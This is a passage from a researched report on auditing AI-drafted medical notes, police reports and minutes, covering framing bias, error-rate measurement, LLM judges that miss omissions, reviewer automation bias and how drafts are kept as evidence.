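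Comparing an AI scribe to a colleague rather than a stenographer is useful because it prompts the doctor to look for wrong words and also check what the scribe left out and whose version of events it adopted. But a colleague can usually explain afterwards why they omitted something, and a language model can't reliably do that.

*Clinician as editor* (Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion and calls for doctors to be trained as editors. Huntington, a practising clinician piloting a scribe, had seen scribes use potentially judgemental language and confuse the clinician's story with the patient's. The article also warns that language models are likely to force contradictory stories into a coherent one. For example, a patient may first say that she fell on Monday and later that it was at the weekend. A note with only one date would hide the contradiction, which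 could be a sign that she is confused or that there is something she is afraid to say.

Neither article measures how often any of this happens. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that a University of Edinburgh review of 27 papers found that the evidence on the risks of AI scribes is thin.

### People slant records too

Doctors' notes also contain slanted language. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. Another study, cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, found it in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on the type of note. The researchers probably counted very different things,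 so a hospital comparing its AI scribe's notes with its doctors' should apply one definition to both.

Police officers have long reshaped what people tell them. In *Story Generations* (1991), the linguists Linda Jönsson and Per Linell compared Swedish police interviews with the reports that officers wrote from them. The officers turned rambling exchanges into orderly stories that were more precise than what the suspects had said and focused on what mattered legally. Readers of such a report can't easily tell which details the suspect volunteered and which came from the officer's questions.

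In England, Derek Bentley was hanged in 1953 for his part in the murder of a policeman. The evidence included a statement that officers said he had dictated without being questioned. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard later found that the statement often used "I then" where most people would say "then I", a habit typical of police statements. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1998, mainly because the trial judge had summed up unfairly. A recording of the interview would have shown who chose the words, without anyone having to infer it from grammar.

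AI could be more biased than human writers, even though people are biased too. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured framing in news summaries from 27 models and found that it was often more common than in summaries written by people. That may not apply to medical notes or police reports, where the human authors have different habits.

A better defence of AI is that the way it describes people is easier to test. Rickman could give Gemma the same case twice with only the gender changed, but a social worker would notice the repetition. If a test reveals a slant, the supplier can change the model or its instructions. Any change, including a bad one, will apply to every later record.

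Fixes have worked only partly so far. In the study by Du and colleagues, at most 63% of statements kept their original level of uncertainty, even with instructions to preserve it. The San Diego researchers tried 18 methods of reducing bias and invention, and none worked in every case. One method made negative words less likely to appear, which could play down a real assault in a police report.

### A check for fair wording

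Before buying a tool, and again after each major update, an institution can test for bias by swapping identities in a sample of past transcripts. It should change one trait at a time, such as gender or race, and exclude cases where the change would alter the facts. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy for this reason. Because a tool can produce different drafts from the same transcript, the tester should generate several drafts of each version and check whether drafts from different versions differ more than drafts from the same version. Fifty transcripts might be enough to reveal a large bias, but detecting a small one could take hundreds.

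Testers should compare particular words and topics, such as "refused" or mentions of pain, rather than rely on tone scores. Scores from the two tone-scoring tools that Rickman used barely agreed. A third tool gave different scores to texts that were identical except for gender, so Rickman dropped it.

For an individual draft, the checker can underline each verb that describes what someone said or did, especially "admitted", "refused" and "fled", and find the words in the source that justify it. A missing hedge such as "I think" leaves no trace in the draft, so the checker should mark the hedges in the source and then look for each one in the draft. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* suggests also checking whether the summary still attributes each claim to the right source, or presents one person's view as a consensus. Software can search thousands of records for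 suspicious words, but a person has to check the results, since "refused" is the right word when someone did refuse.

The person described should also read the draft, or hear it read aloud, while they still remember the conversation. The signatory should ask them whether it is fair as well as correct. A patient asked only about mistakes might accept "non-compliant with medication" as true, but if asked whether it was fair, she might explain that the tablets made her sick.

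This won't work for every record. A suspect may need a lawyer's advice before commenting on a police report, and a parent may object to an accurate account of neglect. In these cases, a colleague who hasn't seen the draft could listen to the recording and write a few sentences about what happened. If the colleague writes "walked away" where the draft has "fled", the signatory should replay that part of the recording.

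## Measuring how often the record is wrong

A claim such as "5% of notes contain an error" depends on who checked the notes, what they compared them with and what they counted as an error. An institution should settle all three before counting, or it cannot compare the result with a supplier's figure or with its own result next year.

### How to run an audit

1. Draw a random sample of records. An auditor can add extra records from difficult settings but should report them separately. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's visits use an interpreter, and that an audit of 100 interpreted and 100 ordinary visits finds errors in 40% and 10% of the notes. The clinic's overall rate is 13%, not 25%.
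2. Fix the source. Checkers should use the recording, because a transcript made by the same product repeats whatever the product misheard.
3. List the facts that the source establishes, one per line, with the words that support each. The person making the list should not have seen the record, since a fluent note makes it easy to forget what is missing.
4. Grade each fact's importance by a written rule.
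5. Look for each fact in the record.
6. Look for support in the source for each statement in the record.

The last two steps catch different errors. This table shows three errors in an invented note of a telephone consultation about a cough.

| Error in the note | Checking the facts against the note | Checking the note against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out that the patient coughed up blood | Finds it | Misses it |
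| Adds "lungs clear", though nobody examined the patient | Misses it | Finds it |
| Records a planned chest X-ray as done | Finds it | Finds it |

Graders need written definitions of how important an error is, because people and models judge importance differently. The company Composo used three grades in the two studies that make up most of the evidence here. A "critical" error could plausibly change treatment or safety, a "supporting" error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a "peripheral" error has no plausible consequence. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that two language models grading the same details without these definitions barely agreed (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.66 when the definitions were used, but a different pair of models did that grading, so the definitions may not explain the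 whole improvement.

An institution should audit first drafts to measure how often the software makes errors, and separately audit signed records to measure how often the records later readers rely on are wrong.

### What an audit of 565 notes found

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published the most detailed audit of this kind, which compared three commercial scribes and is the source of several earlier examples. The scribes wrote 565 notes from 142 simulated or scripted consultations.

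Claude Opus 5, a language model, went through every note twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for one type of error, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and a second model, GPT-5.5, then read the note and the transcript and tried to refute each of these candidates. A third model settled their disagreements. 618 candidates survived, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one.

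In ten telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded physical examinations, which accounted for 42 of the confirmed findings. Another note gave half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

The 618 findings include many duplicates, because several passes could catch the same mistake. The researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. The share of notes with an error is a safer figure to quote, since duplicates can't inflate it. It also describes the typical note better than an average does, because more than two-thirds of the notes had no confirmed error and one had 18 findings.

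Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which candidate errors the models had confirmed. Fox, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The models therefore probably rejected many real errors, but the clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items overall and may have been too ready to agree.

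Composo sells tools for evaluating AI, so it benefits if buyers worry about unchecked notes. The researchers didn't use its commercial products to measure the errors, and they released their instructions and findings so that others can repeat the audit. They didn't name the scribes or release the notes. They had no human-written notes for comparison, so readers can't tell from the 31.3% figure whether the scribes did worse than doctors. A hospital could find out by auditing some of its doctors' own notes by the same rules.

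### How the review standard changes the result

A review standard is the rule for what counts as an error. To measure its effect, Fox and colleagues had the same model rejudge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, using the same evidence but a different instruction. The original instruction was to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible, and to reject it if in doubt. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

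| Checker | Instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient towards the candidate errors | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of confirmed candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the same notes failed, depending on the standard. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 failed twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

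The standard also affects which errors look common. The original panel confirmed 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the model with the new instruction confirmed 88.5%. Reviewers can easily excuse misplaced text if they are judging whether the note is false, but most would still want to move it.

Which errors to count depends on what the error rate will be used for. A hospital deciding whether to suspend an AI scribe might count only errors that could change treatment. To estimate how long doctors will spend editing the drafts, it should count everything they would correct.

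The dispute over clinical inference described earlier is also about the review standard. *Beyond Literal Summarization* reported far fewer hallucinations with its more permissive judge, but that judge also had a medical knowledge base and could search more of the transcript's fact list for support, so the permissive criteria may not explain the whole difference. Fox and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because they changed only the instruction.

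Some audits count false sentences and others count notes that contain them, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a much lower error rate than a critic reports for the same scribe. If 1.5% of a scribe's sentences are false, close to the rate the Tortus researchers found, and errors fall at random in notes of 30 sentences, about 36% of notes will contain at least one false sentence.

Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three earlier audits but 23% in Fox and colleagues' study, largely because the study's strict models rejected most candidate omissions. The results are much closer when measured as a share of notes, with a confirmed omission in 15.4% of notes in Fox and colleagues' study and 18% at Davis. A buyer should ask every supplier what exact instruction its checkers followed and what total its percentage is based on.

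### Why a doctor's note is a poor answer key

Comparing an AI note with a clinician's note for the same visit is a reliable way to count the AI's errors only if the clinician's note is accurate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a paper from Composo, used language models to check 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some notes also left out the doctor's uncertainty, for example by recording "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

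The figure of 100% also depends on a review standard, and a good short note can leave out some of what people said. But an audit can still go wrong when the reference note omits an allergy, because an AI note that also omits it looks correct and one that includes it looks wrong.

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine trainee emergency physicians with what observers saw and heard in 180 encounters. The observers could confirm an examination for only 53.2% of the body systems that the notes recorded as examined. They may have missed some quick examinations, but an auditor shouldn't treat a doctor's note as proof that an examination took place.

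The answer key should therefore come from the recording, and software can help write it. At Composo, a model listed the facts in scripted consultations for which people had already written their own lists, and it recovered 646 of their 650 facts. That count excludes three of the 30 consultations because their lists failed a quality check. Scripted dialogue is also cleaner than real speech, and an earlier version of the method had presented garbled audio as definite fact, so a person should check some of the lists against the recordings.

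### Why language models miss omissions

Human audits are slow, so many suppliers have an LLM judge compare the note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests how well this works. The researchers paired complete notes with notes that had a single fact missing, added or altered. They counted how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.5.

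Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A judge that Composo uses in its commercial work scored 0.89 and 0.52. Even these scores overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has no complete copy of the note to compare with. Given one note at a time, none of the eight could usefully distinguish notes with an omission from complete ones.

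Omissions are harder for the judge to catch than false sentences because they leave nothing in the note to compare with the transcript. Asking the judge eight times or having software rewrite its instructions helped little, and deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" from the commercial judge's instructions didn't help. Telling it to report important omissions roughly doubled the share it caught, to 26%, but it also flagged 12% of complete notes.

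Omissions were easier to detect when one model first extracted the facts from the transcript, without seeing the note, and another then answered a separate question about each fact, such as whether the note recorded the patient's clindamycin allergy. This method scored 0.79 on omissions, on a test set where the best ordinary judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65. When an ordinary judge was given the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, the improvement was only about a third as large.

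An overall score is bad at detecting omissions because one missing fact hardly changes it. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission 92.9%. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was missing worked better. The researchers also tested a checker that is cheaper to run, a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then look for each one.

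| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | Cost per note | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

Both checkers miss most omissions. They do worst when a fact missing from one section of the note appears in another. In 57 such notes, the first checker flagged none and the second flagged four. If a penicillin allergy appeared only in the family history, both would probably fail to flag the omission. Checking each section separately might help, but the researchers have not tested this.

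The test was built from lists of facts, so it may favour a checker that uses lists of facts. The researchers' best evidence against this comes from real scribe notes. When the fact-by-fact checker flagged a note with a confirmed omission, three-quarters of the time it named the same omission that their earlier audit had found. This share is approximate because they matched the two descriptions by shared words.

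The fact-by-fact method scored 0.66 on added or altered content, worse than the ordinary judges, because a note that invents a drug can still contain every fact on the list. An institution that automates its audit therefore needs a separate check that starts from the note's statements, as a human auditor does.

The main tests used judge models from one family, which mostly answered without reasoning first. Allowing one ordinary judge to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, and a model from Google's Gemini family scored 0.68 on a larger set of notes. Newer models may do better, so a buyer should ask for current results that report omissions separately.

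### How many records to check

The physicians at Davis found omissions in 64 of the 356 drafts they rated, or 18%. Another sample of 356 would have given a slightly different figure. The usual margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* records is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 18% of a sample of 356 records contain errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 356), or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 14% and 22%. An auditor needs four times as many records to halve the margin.

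The formula assumes that the records are independent, but 31 physicians rated those 356 drafts, and drafts from the same physician tend to resemble each other, so the real margin of error is somewhat wider. The margin also covers only chance variation in which drafts were sampled and doesn't account for omissions that the physicians had themselves forgotten.

A small sample can contain no errors even when the full set of records has many. Suppose an auditor checks 100 notes and finds no serious error. If 3% of all notes had one, the chance of drawing 100 clean notes would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. The audit therefore can't rule out a rate of about 3%, which would mean 3,000 notes with serious errors a year at a hospital that writes 100,000. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after a clean sample is 3 divided by the number of records checked. Ruling out a rate above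 1% takes about 300 clean records, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Most institutions can't check 3,000 records by hand, but they can search for particular serious errors, for example by listing every telephone consultation whose note has a physical examination section. A search like this won't measure the overall error rate, but it can find a dangerous fault that a random sample of 100 records would probably miss.

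Comparing two products also takes more records than buyers may expect. If one makes errors in 20% of notes and the other in 30%, an auditor needs about 290 notes from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer may be enough if both products write up the same consultations. Fox and colleagues sampled 115 notes from all three scribes combined, which narrowed the failure rate only to between 20.5% and 36.6%.

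### What a checker's error rates mean in practice

Suppose a hospital runs the single-prompt checker on 1,000 notes, of which 15.4% have an omission. This example is only an illustration, because it combines an omission rate from scribe notes with results from specially made test notes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission | 57 | 97 | 154 |
| Notes without one | 52 | 794 | 846 |
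| Total | 109 | 891 | 1,000 |

The checker flags about 109 notes, and about half of those flags are right. It misses 97 notes that lack something important. These make up about 11% of the notes it passes, compared with 15.4% of all notes before the check, so staff can't assume that an unflagged note is complete.

In a clinic with fewer omissions, a larger share of the checker's flags would be wrong, even if it worked equally well there. If only 3% of notes had an omission, the checker would flag about 71 notes per 1,000, and only about 11 of those would have one. Doctors who found that most flags were wrong would probably start to ignore them.

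The checker's own rates also vary between settings. When the researchers ran it on 261 of the real scribe notes, it flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the audit had found none. It flagged 30% of the latter group for one scribe and 71% for another. Real notes leave out many small things, whereas each test note lacked exactly one fact. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been real omissions that the strict audit had rejected.

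A stricter cut-off brought the figures on these notes to 32.2% and 5.2%. The researchers chose it using the same notes, so it might do worse on new ones. A hospital should set the cut-off on its own notes, test it on a separate batch and repeat the test whenever the scribe or the checker changes.

### What quality scales can and cannot measure

Many studies of AI scribes use PDQI-9, the five-point quality scale described earlier. According to *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, raters judge accuracy by how well the note fits the description "The note is true. It is free of incorrect information". A rater without the recording can't know whether the note is true, and even a rater with it gives a general impression and doesn't have to list what is missing.

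A higher total score can also hide lower accuracy. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI notes scored 0.17 points lower for accuracy but higher overall, partly because they scored 0.78 points higher for organisation.

Researchers disagree about the scale's reliability. The study of American veterans' primary care that quotes the definition above calls PDQI-9 valid and highly reliable, citing earlier work. But Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, found that the scale could not distinguish good emergency department notes from poor ones. Fox and colleagues report that the correlation between two raters' scores for the same notes was only 0.07.

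Raters can give similar scores without agreeing on which notes are better or worse. In a more recent study, *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators scored 55 notes on whether they were "free from hallucination". The groups gave identical scores to 74.5% of the notes and never differed by more than one point. Yet their intraclass correlation, which measures agreement about which notes are better or worse, was 0.00. This can happen when both groups give nearly every note top marks and mark down different notes. The scores would then not help identify which notes contain invented content.

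A hospital can still use PDQI-9 to find out whether clinicians consider a scribe's notes readable and well organised, but it shouldn't treat the scores as an error rate.

### Auditing police reports and minutes

Few comparable audits of police reports and minutes exist. Studies of police drafts have mostly relied on readers' impressions, and evaluations of council tools have focused on time. The procedure used to audit medical notes would work for these records with some changes to the list of facts, but the percentages are likely to differ because the recordings, the software and the purpose of the record are all different.

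For a police report, the list of facts should come from the video as well as the audio, or it will miss the same silent acts as the draft. An auditor should put observations that can't be checked, such as a smell the officer noticed, in a separate category instead of counting them as errors. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could work together to grade how important each fact is, since a fact that seems minor to one may seem decisive to the other.

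Auditors should also score facts separately from explanations. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* concerns hospital incident reports, which, like police reports, must state what happened and why. The raters' larger disagreements were mostly about the explanations. Two auditors will probably agree more readily on whether a driver stopped at a red light than on whether the report adequately explains why the officer searched the car. If a department combines facts and explanations in one score, it won't know whether a change in that score comes from the drafts or from how the auditors judged them.

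Errors in minutes are most usefully counted by decision. The list of items to check should include each decision, with its vote, conditions, deadline and main reason, and any interests that members declared. If one of a meeting's ten decisions has the wrong deadline, the error rate is 10%. Counting faulty meetings instead would treat that meeting the same as one in which every decision was wrong. Many committees make so few decisions a year that a clerk can check them all against the recordings, which eliminates sampling error.

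## Reviewing and signing a draft

How many of an AI system's errors reach the file depends on the person who reviews and signs the draft.

### What a signature asserts

A doctor who signs a note adopts it as their own account of the visit. An officer who signs Axon's standard statement states that the report matches their recollection and that they would testify to it. A clerk who signs minutes states that the minutes record what the meeting decided, and the members usually approve the minutes later. A court reporter certifies that the transcript is a true and complete account of the hearing.

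Of these, the court reporter's certificate is the clearest about how the text compares with the source. A doctor or an officer can honestly sign after checking the draft only against memory, so they also vouch for any details they have forgotten or misremembered.

Suppliers and policies rely on the signature because it works with any product and makes a named person responsible for mistakes. Fox and colleagues write that with AI scribes, "the reassurance offered is that a clinician signs every note". Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, quotes Axon's advice that departments remind officers "they are responsible for making the final decisions". The signatory still has to notice any mistakes in the draft.

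### How many errors reviewers catch

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested this with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. The physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, edited them if they wished and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a mistake in a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

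In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

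*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that physicians reviewing draft replies to patient messages caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That comparison rests on only four drafts, and it may not apply to medical notes. The physicians could look at the patient's message to notice that the reply ignored a warning sign in it. A doctor reviewing a note has to remember what the patient said, which may be harder, although the doctor took part in the conversation.

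An older study, Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, reports that 7% of replies drafted by GPT-4 would have been unsafe if sent unedited. If physicians missed two-thirds of those, nearly 5% of all replies would still be unsafe when sent.

Reviewers do better with the source beside them and plenty of time. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians, all co-authors, compare AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the original text. Without software help, they marked 50.4% of the important omissions labelled by a language model. Their individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%. They spent about 11 minutes on each summary, which few doctors could spend on every note.

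According to *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, the most encouraging result is for notes produced by speech recognition, where human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words often make a sentence read oddly, so reviewers may find them more easily than details a language model has made up in fluent prose.

### How long signatories spend and what they change

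*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 American emergency departments. Clinicians spent about as long actively editing AI-drafted notes as their other notes, although they typed 722 fewer characters. The timer excluded periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it could have missed some careful reading. It also left out the time clinicians spent composing their other notes, so AI may still have saved time overall.

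Surveys suggest that checking is incomplete. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used AI for documentation, mostly ChatGPT. These users estimated that they checked 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line, though the true share could be lower, since people may overstate how carefully they work. Of these users, 64.3% had found an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less.

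British general practitioners also differ widely in how often they correct AI drafts. Among 141 users of AI scribes surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% said they corrected nearly all their documents and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. Some of those who make few corrections may have better drafts, while others may be missing errors.

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians make their heaviest edits in the assessment and plan. This focus makes sense, since the Tortus researchers found unsupported statements most often in the plan. When clinicians replace a passage, they add hedges more often than they remove them, according to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), possibly to restore uncertainty that the draft left out.

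Many edits to a draft do little for its accuracy, so a hospital can't treat heavy editing as proof of careful review. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited notes from an experimental system that had interviewed actors playing patients. Many of the edits shortened the notes, and independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after editing.

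### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

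The review considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes this bias worse, but it found no study that had tested the idea directly.

Better software could also make reviewers less alert, because a doctor who has read 40 correct notes in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have become less attentive because most of the drafts were fine.

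People, like automated judges, may miss omissions because there is no text to look at, but the evidence is mixed. *For the record* suggests people may find omissions particularly hard to identify, while the physicians in Biro's study missed both kinds of error about equally often.

Reviewing a draft takes time, so clinicians under time pressure have an incentive to approve it quickly. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, or 90 minutes for 20 patients. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the AI-drafted text but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to verify all of it. Editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient may even take longer than writing one, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When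 Writing to Patients* (2026).

Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, compares this pressure to speeding up a factory line while ordering workers to be careful. Managers come to expect a pace that leaves no time for checking, then blame the workers when something goes wrong. Stanley concludes that designers should plan for people who take shortcuts.

### Whether a draft can change the signatory's memory

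*Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) argues that the recording and the officer's memory should be two separate sources of evidence. An officer who starts from an AI draft may lose details that only they noticed, such as whether someone seemed frightened. The draft may also include words that the microphone picked up but the officer didn't hear. If a bystander muttered something about drugs, the officer could later use it to justify a search that had no lawful basis at the time.

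Experiments show that AI can distort memory, though under different conditions from reviewing a draft. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot interviewed people as witnesses, asked misleading questions and confirmed some of their wrong answers. These people formed nearly three times as many false memories as the control group, and a week later 36.8% of their responses were still false memories.

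A police draft contains no questions for the officer or praise for wrong answers, and most of it may be true, so its effect on the officer's memory could be much smaller. It could even correct a mistaken memory. In a direct test, all the officers would read a draft with one false detail, but half would write their own account first. A week later, researchers would ask all of them what happened.

Axon is right that officers remain responsible, but that doesn't address the argument about memory. If a draft has changed what an officer remembers, the officer will check the draft against the changed memory and find that the two agree. Watching the footage before writing can have the same effect, so banning AI drafts wouldn't solve the problem. Stanley wants officers to give their account before they see any recording.

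### An illustration: what reaches the file

Suppose a hospital's AI scribe drafts 100,000 notes a year and 2.5% of them, or 2,500, contain a serious error. If doctors catch 60% of these errors, they correct 1,500 notes and sign 1,000 that are seriously wrong. These figures are invented, and 60% may be too high. If doctors caught only a third, as in Biro's experiment, they would sign about 1,670 seriously wrong notes.

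Now suppose an update halves the error rate, so that 1,250 drafts have a serious error. If doctors come to trust the scribe and catch only 20% of those errors, 1,000 bad notes still reach the file. The hospital would see better drafts and fewer corrections, and could easily conclude that its records had improved.

Review also takes a lot of time. Checking 100,000 drafts at 4.5 minutes each takes 7,500 hours, or five hours for each of the 1,500 serious errors caught in the first example. That may be worthwhile if the error could kill someone.

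### Designs that could improve review

| Remedy | What it can help to catch | What it can miss | Evidence from human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one's own account first | Omissions and changes to memory | Anything the signatory has forgotten | No direct test with AI drafts |
| Links from each sentence to the recording | Unsupported statements and misheard words | Omissions | Home Office summaries without references took longer to check |
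| Checklist of facts from the source | Omissions | Inventions and silent acts | Bedi and colleagues' small trial, with mixed results |
| Blanks that the signatory must fill | Missing details that the template asks for | Anything the template doesn't ask for | No test of their effect on errors |
| Planted test errors | Signing without reading | Subtle errors, if the planted ones are absurd | No test of their effect on real errors |
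| Second reader | Errors the first reader overlooked | Errors that only the recording reveals | Police supervisors, without footage, approved AI-assisted reports as often as others |

Writing one's own account first is the only one of these methods that protects the signatory's memory. The account can be short. A doctor could note the diagnosis, the plan and any worrying symptom before opening the draft, then check that the draft includes each one. Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account, which software would transcribe and tidy up, and that departments keep the audio.

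Links help the reviewer find the relevant seconds of a recording instead of searching through an hour of it. They should open the audio, not just the transcript.

Bedi and colleagues tested a kind of checklist, using software that marks facts in the source that seem to be missing from the summary and summary sentences that the source doesn't seem to support. The hospital first chooses what share of omissions the software may miss on average, which was 15% in the main tests. The software then uses labelled examples to set how readily it flags a fact.

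With these flags on screen, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software marked rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. But the clinicians themselves marked only 60.3%, a rise that could be due to chance, and they marked only about half of the facts the software flagged. Editing improved the summaries by about the same amount with or without the flags. The trial, which used an earlier version of the software, suggests that a tool should make the reviewer add or reject each flagged fact instead of just displaying it.

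Checking the flagged sentences could be a lot of work. In the clinicians' trial, only 17.7% of the omission flags pointed to a real omission, according to the model's labels. In the main tests, the software flagged 29% of the sentences in consultations and 66% of those in the long records used for one hospital's discharge summaries. A reviewer who has to read two-thirds of a record might as well read all of it, so this kind of checklist suits short consultations best.

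Reviewers should also type their corrections themselves. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing its draft directly, but introduced errors.

Stanley reports that Axon's chief executive said most police agencies wouldn't use planted errors. Planted errors may be more useful as a test than as a daily safeguard. An institution could add plausible errors to copies of old drafts, give reviewers the recordings and count how many errors they catch. The copies would have to stay out of the live system. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to tell a good review process from a poor one.

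If the errors the first reader missed were as easy to catch as any others, a second reader in the first example above would also catch 60% of them, reducing the 1,000 bad notes to 400. In practice, a plausible error that fooled the first reader will often fool the second, so the second reader needs the recording.

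## Keeping the evidence and letting people contest the record

When the signatory misses an error, the person it harms may be the only one with a reason to look for it. That person has to notice the error, prove it and persuade someone to correct it.

Suppose a driver goes to hospital after a crash in California. A doctor and a police officer are both in the room, and both are recording. The driver says, "I didn't fall asleep." The doctor's AI scribe and the officer's drafting software both hear "did" instead of "didn't", so the medical note and the police report each state that he said he fell asleep at the wheel. To contest that sentence, he needs five things:

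- Notice that AI drafted the record. Without it, he may assume that the sentence is what the officer remembers hearing.
- The recording, which can prove that he said "didn't".
- The first draft, which can show whether the sentence was there before the officer edited anything.
- The audit trail, which shows who generated, changed and approved the record, and from which recording.
- Someone with the power to correct it.

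The recording is the most valuable evidence because it can prove that a sentence in a police report is false. A first draft containing the same sentence shows only that the error arose before the officer's edits. Yet the American laws on AI-written police reports deal mainly with disclosing the use of AI and keeping drafts.

### What Draft One keeps

In 2025, EFF investigated Draft One using Axon's manuals and documents it had requested from police departments. At the time, the program did not save the first draft. Officers could edit it in a browser tab and paste the result into the report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the tab. An Axon product manager said this was "by design" because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

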